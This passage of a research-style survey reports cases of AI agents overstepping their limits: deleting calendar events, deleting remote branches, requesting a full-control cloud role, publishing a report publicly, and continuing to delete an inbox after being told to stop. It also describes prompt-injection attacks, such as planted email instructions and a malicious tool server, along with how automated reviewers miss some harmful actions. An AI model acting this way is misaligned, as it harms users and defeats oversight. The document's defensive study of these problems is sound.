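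In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. A separate program then compares the old and new rules, and Progent accepts the change automatically only if the new rules allow no calls that the old ones don't already allow. Any other change needs approval from a person or a rule the user has set.

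In the emailed-tasks example, the model reads the task list and requests access to recent emails and Slack. This expansion requires approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can limit messages to that name without asking for approval. If a recent email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, the rules still do not allow the agent to send email.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Newer models resist more attacks without Progent than GPT-4o does,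 so the absolute improvement would now be smaller. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues report a result that bears directly on the argument of Wu and colleagues. When they fixed the rules at the start of each task and allowed no changes, the attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell to 2.5%. They explain that many requests stated a goal clear enough to work out most of the necessary permissions. Only 6% of the changes that Progent later proposed added permissions. At least in this benchmark, then, needs that nobody could list at installation were often clear once the user had stated the task.

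*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent to loosen its rules during an update. Comparing the old and new rules prevents this from happening silently, but does not help if the user approves the harmful change.

### AC4A's resource types

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the user's data instead of to tools. Each application arranges its data in a hierarchy of resource types. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines part of that hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026 or creating an event on 29 June.

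Permissions declared in advance can prevent overreach even when there is no attacker. Sharma and Grossman imagine a user who asks an agent to find room in the calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes other events to make room. An agent with read-only access to the calendar could not delete them.

AC4A applies the same permissions whether the agent uses an application through its API or its web page. On a web page, it hides the parts the agent may not see or use. Someone first has to write a file that maps parts of the page to resources. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A leaves any unmapped part of the page visible to the agent, whereas AgentBound blocks access to anything left out of its manifest.

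Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A in two case studies but did not measure how often it stops attacks or obstructs legitimate work. Results for the other systems are hard to compare because Shi and colleagues counted attacks, Zhu and colleagues measured how close the permissions were to the minimum, and Bühler and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of manifests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no agreed criteria and recommends also measuring wrongly refused actions and the work required of users.

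### A travel-booking agent

Suppose a user in Seattle asks an agent to find a free day in June 2026, book a flight to Salt Lake City and add it to the calendar. The agent's developer could list the necessary services in a manifest at installation. A system such as AC4A could instead grant permissions for this particular trip:

| Service | Manifest at installation | Permissions for the trip |
|---|---|---|
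| Calendar | Read and change all events | Read June 2026; create an event on 29 June |
| Travel site | Search for and book any trip | Search for flights; book the flight the user chose |
| Wallet | Read all cards | Read one card |
| Email and files | None | None |

One of Sharma and Grossman's case studies was a similar task with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that flight. Even then, it could not read the credit card. The researchers deliberately triggered the forbidden requests and granted the permissions by hand, so the study shows that AC4A can enforce such limits, but not that users would choose them correctly.

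The specific permissions protect the calendar much better. If someone planted an instruction on a travel page to delete the user's July appointments, the manifest would allow the deletion, but the permissions for the trip would not. The specific permissions also require more work, because the table contains five separate grants for one journey. Wu and colleagues are right that the user cannot make all five at the beginning, since nobody knows which flight to allow until the agent has searched.

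But the manifest is still useful. It gives the agent no access to email or files, so planted text cannot make it send out the user's inbox. This protection works even if a language model misinterprets the task or the user approves a bad request in the middle of a booking. The two lists work best together, where the manifest sets the most the agent can ever do and the second list narrows that for each task. Progent supports this by letting a user or company set permanent rules, and the rules for a task cannot allow anything the permanent ones forbid.

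### Harm within correct permissions

Even if the agent has exactly the permissions in the right-hand column, a misleading page could persuade it to recommend an expensive flight, which the user might then choose. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an attacker from influencing a choice among valid options. AC4A cannot yet express a spending limit, such as allowing only purchases under $200. Progent could enforce one if the booking tool takes the price as an argument, but the agent might still pick a bad flight within the limit.

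The agent also needs the card number to pay. AC4A controls whether the agent may read it, but does not track where the number goes afterwards. Preventing the agent from entering it on the wrong site would require something like CaMeL's labels.

Permissions can also outlast the task. AC4A keeps each permission until someone removes it. If the user lets the agent change an event on 29 June, that permission would still allow it to delete another of the day's events weeks later. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but Sharma and Grossman have not worked out who should decide when they expire.

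Bühler and colleagues found a more serious example in their tests. A malicious server that provided the time had a description instructing the agent to redirect the user's cryptocurrency transfers. AgentBound did not stop the attack because the time server needed no additional permissions. The agent would make the transfer through a different server that already had permission to do so.

Browser extensions have the same limitation. An ad blocker that asks for access to every website may need all of it, but an attacker who takes over the extension can read every page the user visits.

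## Asking the user to approve

An agent can cause harm even with permissions it needs, so before it acts, many products also show the user a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action or one kind of access. Prompts make sense when the user has information the software lacks, such as whether a colleague may see a document. But browsers relied on prompts for years, and people often accepted them without reading them.

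### When an answer counts as consent

Clicking "Allow" amounts to consent only if four conditions hold:

1. The user notices the request.
2. The user understands what it would allow.
3. The user can refuse, and the refusal lasts.
4. The answer governs what the software does next.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied phone apps using a standard model of how people respond to warnings, in which noticing and understanding are early steps. They note that if any step fails, the later ones are irrelevant. Refusal and enforcement depend more on the software. Even an attentive user has not really consented if the same request keeps returning until they give in, or if accepting one action also permits a hundred others.

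Prompts can also make each other less effective through consent fatigue, the decline in attention as people answer many of them. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may click before reading the next one.

### ActiveX dialogs and click-to-play

The ActiveX installation dialog was easy to notice because it interrupted the user and required an answer, but it was harder to understand. Even the simplified version in Microsoft's *Part 5*, a chapter of its guide to a 2004 Windows update, showed only the file name, the publisher and a general warning about risk, without explaining what the control would do.

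Refusing was even harder because, according to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Untrusted Publishers Mitigations*, users could permanently trust a publisher but not permanently block one. A page could ask again after every refusal, and many people installed software just to stop the prompts. Microsoft later let users block a publisher and limited each page to one prompt per control. The dialog still failed the fourth condition, because a native control, once accepted, could do anything the user could.

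Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested how much people noticed in a similar dialog. They paid people to review online games, one of which seemed to require Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plugin. An imitation Windows dialog gave the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft", and that misspelling was the only clue that something was wrong. In the plain version of the dialog, people accepted the plugin almost as often from the impostor (53 of 87, or 61%) as from Microsoft (64 of 101, or 63%). Afterwards, 44 of the 53 people who accepted it from the impostor could not pick out the publisher's name from a list.

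In a pilot, some people noticed the false name but installed the plugin anyway. They often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. In a second experiment, the dialog requested permissions for a Flash game. About 57% of people let the game store a website cookie, and 51% gave it access to every file on the computer.

Browsers later introduced click-to-play, which keeps a plugin from running until the user clicks on it. Internet Explorer had already moved in this direction by showing installation dialogs only after the user clicked a bar above the page. Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 2)* explains that malicious pages could otherwise bombard visitors with these dialogs. According to Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer*, Internet Explorer 9 added ActiveX Filtering. If the user turned it on, the browser blocked controls automatically and displayed an icon in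 the address bar.

These designs make refusal easy. A user who overlooks the bar or icon may miss a video, but no control runs. The designs do less to help users understand what they are approving. Clicking on a video shows only that the user wants to watch it. The user still can't tell whether the page is trying to exploit a bug in the plugin, and once the plugin runs, it has the same powers as before. A page can also make refusal harder by withholding what the user came for, as the fake game site did.

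### Warnings at installation

Chrome's installation warnings for extensions meet the fourth condition better, because the browser limits each extension to the permissions it declared. The best evidence on whether people notice and understand such warnings comes from Android, from the period when it showed users a list of permissions before installing an app and they had to accept the whole list or cancel.

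Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. About 90% of apps displayed a warning listing their permissions, and about 17% of each group looked at it. In the observed group, 42% did not know the warning existed, and another ten people (42%) knew about it but did not look. Three of those ten said they used to read it, which suggests consent fatigue.

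Even fewer people understood the permissions. Only eight of 302 people, or 3%, correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Some of the confusion came from the headings. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and about a third of those asked about it thought it let an app charge their credit card.

People also found it hard to work out what an app could not do. Only nine of the 25 participants correctly answered whether an app on their own phone could secretly send text messages. One who got it wrong had some experience programming for Android. To rule out texting, a user has to know that it requires a separate permission and that this permission is missing from the list. Extension warnings pose the same problem because they list only the powers an extension has.

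Still, five of the 25 participants understood permissions reasonably well and had looked at them at least some of the time. Felt and colleagues thought such people might protect others by writing critical reviews. Five participants could also describe an app they had rejected because of its permissions, although two of them scored very poorly on understanding.

Chrome's warnings may be easier to learn than Android's, which covered 134 permissions. But Heule and colleagues found that most popular extensions triggered the same broad warning, so it did little to distinguish risky extensions from ordinary ones.

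### Browser warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in *Alice in Warningland* that asking users about security can be useful, although the studies above could suggest that it is pointless. They analyzed 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. The warnings filled the page and discouraged users from continuing. The table shows how often users continued anyway.

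| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that tries to trick visitors) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. Unlike an installation dialog, the malware and phishing warnings appeared only for sites on a list of known threats, and the list was rarely wrong. Users did not have to evaluate a publisher or a permission, and the safe choice was obvious.

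Certificate warnings were less reliable because a legitimate but badly configured site could also trigger one. Chrome's results are consistent with users tiring of these warnings. Users continued past the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and they did so faster. Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember that the user had accepted a site. The repetition may have tired Chrome's users, but it also inflated the rate at which they appeared to continue, since someone who returned to the same site nine times was counted nine times.

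Extra clicks and help links seemed to achieve little in browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Users clicked the help link in Chrome's certificate warnings only 1.6% of the time. Adding "Are you sure?" or a link to more details after an agent asks "Allow?" may therefore help little.

An agent's prompts are more like certificate warnings than malware warnings. If an agent asks about every command, a prompt gives the user no reason to suspect that a particular command is dangerous.

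### How people answer Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. If 3% of the commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, far more than the 3% of commands they reject. A plan explains the work before it begins, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference does not measure attention alone, but it does show that users often say no when they can judge what the agent is proposing.

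A single command can be harder to judge. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", possibly meaning only those on their own computer, and the agent deleted remote branches. To catch the mistake in an approval prompt, the user would have had to notice that the command affected the remote copy of the code.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they are tired of being asked. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programming tools such as Python to run any code, which is nearly as broad. Permission checks are bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

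An allow-rule can be sensible if it covers only a harmless command, such as one that formats code. But a user who allows all Python code because they are tired of approving tests has also allowed code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured how well people detect danger. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command.

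The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
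| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, and missed the other 110. Adding the tester raises detection by only 0.6 percentage points over auto mode alone.

Here people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the ones it blocked, which limits their usefulness as a second check. Perhaps the commands that the model classified as harmless also looked harmless to people.

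The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show whether individual testers got worse as they tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

Fatigue is still a likely explanation, because other experiments found similar declines. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same dialog repeatedly and then changed its text. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third with more repetition.

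The testers were not protecting their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 53% of all participants continued past a certificate warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. People working on their own projects might therefore catch more dangerous commands, but even triple the testers' detection rate would be only about 41%.

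Other features of the experiment may have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew someone was evaluating their work, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Each session also contained exactly one such command, probably more than most real sessions do. People who almost never see a dangerous command have even less reason to look for one. But each person was tested only once, so the experiment cannot show whether people become more alert after a narrow escape.

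A reviewer also has to let harmless commands through, and the comparison does not show how often the testers or auto mode blocked them. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The experiment is strong evidence against using a stream of routine prompts as the main safeguard. It is much weaker evidence about how well a person reviews one important decision with time to think. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

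### Fewer prompts at better moments

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, treat human attention as a limited resource and argue that a system should interrupt people only when it has no better option. They propose choosing a method for each permission separately:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or abuse would merely be annoying, the system allows it without asking. It should keep a record so that the user can identify a misbehaving app.
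2. If the user starts the action or can alter it, the system makes approval part of the task. Choosing a photo, for example, gives an app access to that photo.
3. If an action fits neither description but can wait for an answer, the system shows a prompt when the app attempts it.
4. The system asks at installation only if the action must later work without the user's immediate approval.

When they applied this procedure to 83 smartphone permissions, 55% did not require asking the user and 23% could be built into the task. Another 16% needed a prompt during use, and 6% needed a warning at installation. In 20 popular iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of 0.25 prompts per app. This was a preliminary design exercise and did not test whether people would read the remaining prompts more carefully.

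The procedure suits agents fairly well. A coding agent can edit files without asking if the user can restore the earlier versions. An email agent can prepare a draft and leave the user to check the recipient and press Send. The draft also shows the user what the agent would send. Agents would then ask for approval only before serious actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared data or transferring money.

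Another good time to ask for approval is when the agent has made a plan, because the user can change it before any harm occurs. But approving a plan satisfies the fourth condition only if software holds the agent to it. Otherwise, planted text could lead the agent to do something else after the user has agreed. CaMeL's interpreter can enforce a plan because the plan is a program, whereas a plan in ordinary prose leaves more room for interpretation.

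Some tasks will still require asking the user again partway through, though the Progent tests suggest this need not happen often. Prompting only when the agent tries to exceed the approved plan would also give the user a reason to pay attention.

The remaining prompts could require more than a click. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people retype the publisher's name before installing the plugin. Acceptance of the impostor's plugin fell to 32%, while 60% still accepted the genuine one. In a separate test, people saw the same dialog many times before it changed. With a plain dialog, 14% noticed the change the first time it appeared, compared with 73% of those who had to retype the relevant text. Retyping was the slowest design, so it would be intolerable for every command. It might suit a large payment, where the user could type the recipient's name.

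Changing a prompt's appearance is less demanding. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) describes a field study in which people installed three apps a day for 15 days. By the end, those who saw warnings with varying designs heeded them 76% of the time, compared with 55% for those who always saw the same design.

Prompting only at irreversible steps has a serious drawback, because it is not always clear which steps are irreversible. An ordinary web request may be enough to send a confidential file to an attacker, and nobody can take the file back. Asking the user about every request would bring back the flood of prompts. Limits on where data may go, such as Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, suit this risk better because they work without the user's attention.

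With fewer prompts, the user also sees fewer of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Users have more time to consider each remaining prompt, but they depend on other safeguards for everything the agent does between prompts.

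## Standing rules and automated reviewers

If users see fewer prompts, something else has to make the decisions they are no longer asked about. With a standing rule, such as "never delete anything", the user decides once and software applies that decision to every later case. A permission predictor uses the user's earlier answers to estimate how they would have answered a new prompt. An automated reviewer judges each action just before it runs.

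Chrome limited a browser extension to the permissions in its manifest, but no reviewer in the browser judged how the extension used them. An extension with access to every page could use the same permission to hide an advertisement or copy a bank statement. A reviewer is more useful for agents because they are prone to overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for. An agent with permission to spend money might buy insurance that nobody requested while planning a trip, even with no attacker involved.

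Telling an agent not to overreach is weaker than setting a rule, because an instruction only influences the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Ordinary software can enforce a rule whatever the model does, and Anthropic says Claude Code's permission rules work this way.

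### Rules that people write themselves

Yan tested whether standing rules protect people with no software background. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

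One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant. The third group first set four rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could allow such actions, forbid them or be asked every time.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
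|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

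The rules failed mainly because participants seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four of their rules. Most overreach therefore reached them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and rules had allowed the other 15 automatically.

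The approval rate for prompts is slightly misleading because people who chose "never" did not see prompts for those actions, and the participants who did see them may have been more permissive. But this cannot explain the whole result, since 60% of all overreaching actions in the group with rules ran, even when the total includes those that "never" rules blocked. Yan had also added participants to that group after the original random assignment. Without them, the gaps were wider, although only 16 people with rules remained.

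The study cannot show why writing rules made people more likely to approve overreach. They may have felt that the rules were protecting them. Participants reported feeling similarly high levels of control under all three designs, so feeling in control was a poor sign of how well they were protected. Their views also shifted during the day. Participants received 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those prompts.

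Not every approval was a mistake, however. Yan defined overreach by what the assigned tasks required, and a participant might have welcomed an unrequested favor. Everyone in the rules group who was asked about the call to the airport approved it. Excluding that call, the approval rates would be about 32%, 40% and 61%, so the call doesn't account for the pattern. But some participants may also have wanted the insurance or the lounge pass.

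Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because a firm rule could have blocked useful actions. Someone who prohibited all spending would have avoided the lounge pass but lost the airport ride. But the assistant never needed private information for the assigned tasks, so "never" would have prevented both attempts to read it without blocking any of them. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". Participants could not have known in advance that the assistant would have no good reason to read private data.

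Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's repeated answers. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. It could also show which actions an "ask" rule would refer to the user for a decision.

Another weakness of plain-language rules is that software has to work out which tools spend money or delete things. Yan used a language model to classify each tool by its name, description and expected inputs. In a simulation of "never" rules, this method failed to block 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The experiment with participants avoided this problem by using classifications that the researcher had checked. A real product would have to deal with these errors as well as users' reluctance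 to commit to a rule.

### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues tried to spare users both the prompts and the rules. They asked 205 people to help train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with various tools. People could choose "always" or "never", or answer yes or no and be asked again next time. A quarter of the questions included data the tool did not need.

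The researchers then combined two programs to predict a person's decisions. The first, a language model, used the person's earlier decisions and details such as their age and attitude to privacy. The second found people who had made similar decisions, much as a shop recommends products based on what similar customers bought. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because people had agreed to share the data in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions tested. A program that always predicted yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, though wrong about every refusal. The predictor scored only 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% when it had their decisions on one to four earlier requests.

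The predictor would have withheld 14.8% of the data people wanted to share, which might delay a task or cause it to fail. It would also have shared 15.2% of the data they wanted to keep private, and nobody can reliably take data back once a tool has it. When Wu and colleagues used only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

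Errors also varied greatly between people. The predictor never wrongly shared data for 37.2% of users, but it was right only 49.0% of the time for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Prediction seems easiest where a mistake would do the least harm, since people largely agreed about sharing their music listening history but disagreed most about data such as account credentials, driver's license numbers and passport documents.

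The test included only decisions marked "always" or "never", so real use would probably be harder. On average, people chose those answers for fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again, much as Yan's participants did.

A predictor trained on users' choices would repeat their mistakes, even if it predicted those choices perfectly. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues present their predictor as a proof of concept and suggest leaving decisions about the most contentious kinds of data to the user.

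### How auto mode reviews an action

An automated reviewer does not need a record of the user's past choices. It compares an action with what the user has asked for and with a list of dangers. Anthropic explains how this works in Claude Code's auto mode:

1. Claude Code first applies the standing rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt takes effect before the reviewer sees the action.
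2. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project's folder, because the user can usually review and undo them.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the model considers it again with more careful reasoning and makes the final decision.
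5. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available to answer, it ends the session.

In auto mode, Claude Code keeps the user's narrow allow-rules but suspends broad ones, such as those for all Python code, so that the commands they cover cannot skip the reviewer.

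The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. But if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

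The reviewer also applies a strict test of consent. Relevance to the user's goal is not enough to authorize an action, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not authorize any changes.

In tests published in March 2026, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

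In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Overreach is hard to judge because a deletion looks much the same whether or not the user wanted it, and a short request often doesn't make clear what the user wanted.

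### Auto mode in real sessions and test attacks

A reviewer can add to permissions by checking whether an action fits the request. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The reviewer blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

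Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how much harm each session had caused and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

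This evidence is useful because it comes from people doing their own work. But users chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks or with more care. A model also did the grading, and flagged sessions are not typical. The comparison supports the view that auto mode is no worse than ordinary manual approval, but it does not prove that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages also don't measure how often serious harm occurs across all sessions.

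Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, looked for the reviewer's weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it access to more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had not simply taught the reviewer to recognize the shared attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the reviewer, so the 7% rate does not estimate how often it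 misses harmful actions in ordinary use.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for everyone using it in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless they or their company have chosen another mode. Some actions still require a prompt, including attempts to delete critical folders.

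### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it relies more on a sandbox. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go outside it, such as using the network or writing to another folder. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes who reviews these requests but gives the agent no new permissions.

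*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

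The two reviewers differ in several ways:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| What it sees | User's messages and tool calls | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| When it stops the agent | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

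Tool results give OpenAI's reviewer more evidence, which it could use to check, for example, whether a job number came from a search. But an attacker can also plant text in those results. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect any system of this type to offer firm guarantees.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This rate can't be compared directly with the 83% that auto mode caught, because Anthropic used real cases. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues treat this approval rate as a measure of convenience, since it shows how rarely the reviewer gets in the way.

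Reviewing fewer actions makes the sandbox more important. If a user lets the agent write to a folder of family photos, a command that deletes the photos will not reach the reviewer. Claude Code has a similar gap for edits inside the project. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to make small, specific changes to the sandbox.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer receives the approval but can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of decision.

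### Why two experiments seem to disagree

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer did much better than human approval. But in Yan's study, people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overreach, slightly more than the 53.9% blocked by those with automated review.

Much of the conflict arises because the two reviewers had different powers. Auto mode can block an action by itself, but Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, so both groups answered the same seven prompts, and the difference in their results came from the people answering. With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if every answer had been independent, the margin of error would have been more than eight percentage points.

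If Yan's reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have prevented all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed, including the airport ride. It detected overreach well, but these results don't show that it could have replaced the participants.

There is still a large gap between Yan's participants, who refused about 60% of overreach, and Anthropic's testers, who refused 14% of dangerous commands. Session length explains only a little of it. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50, but even early in a session, the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands.

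The frequency of bad actions probably matters more. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded that the assistant might go too far. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Real coding work is probably closer to Anthropic's test, judging by the seven refusals in OpenAI's 10,000 actions. Nobody has published a comparable figure for assistants that handle people's email and shopping.

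Anthropic hired professional testers, whereas Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry. The testers should have understood commands better, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why Yan's participants refused more. Neither group had anything real at stake, but Yan told participants that their job was to supervise the assistant.

The most important difference may be the type of harm. Yan's prompts used plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and most people know whether they want that. The effect of a shell command can be hard to spot in a few characters, and a model may recognize the danger faster than a person can. But no model can tell for certain whether someone would like a $25 lounge pass. The experiments support having an automated reviewer check for technical dangers and leaving personal choices to the user.

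A reviewer can also help select which questions reach the user. Yan's reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and no overreaching action ran without the user being asked, although the test covered only one scripted day with a single fixed decision for each action. Amazon's coding tool Kiro now has a similar reviewer, which Giri and Raina (2026) describe in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*. It handles actions the user's rules don't cover, approving routine ones, blocking those it judges unsafe and asking the user when it is unsure. Before it was introduced, users of Kiro's command-line version had approved 97.1% of its prompts.

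Asking the user remains a weak defense against seriously harmful actions, since participants in Yan's study approved almost half of the overreaching actions that the reviewer referred to them. A firm rule forbidding an action is safer when that action is never acceptable. Claude Code applies such rules even when the user has turned off all other checks.

### What users can see and change

Michael and Roesner accept that constant prompts are a poor solution, but they object to what companies have replaced them with. In the five commercial products they examined, the usual replacement was a reviewer that users could barely see or control.

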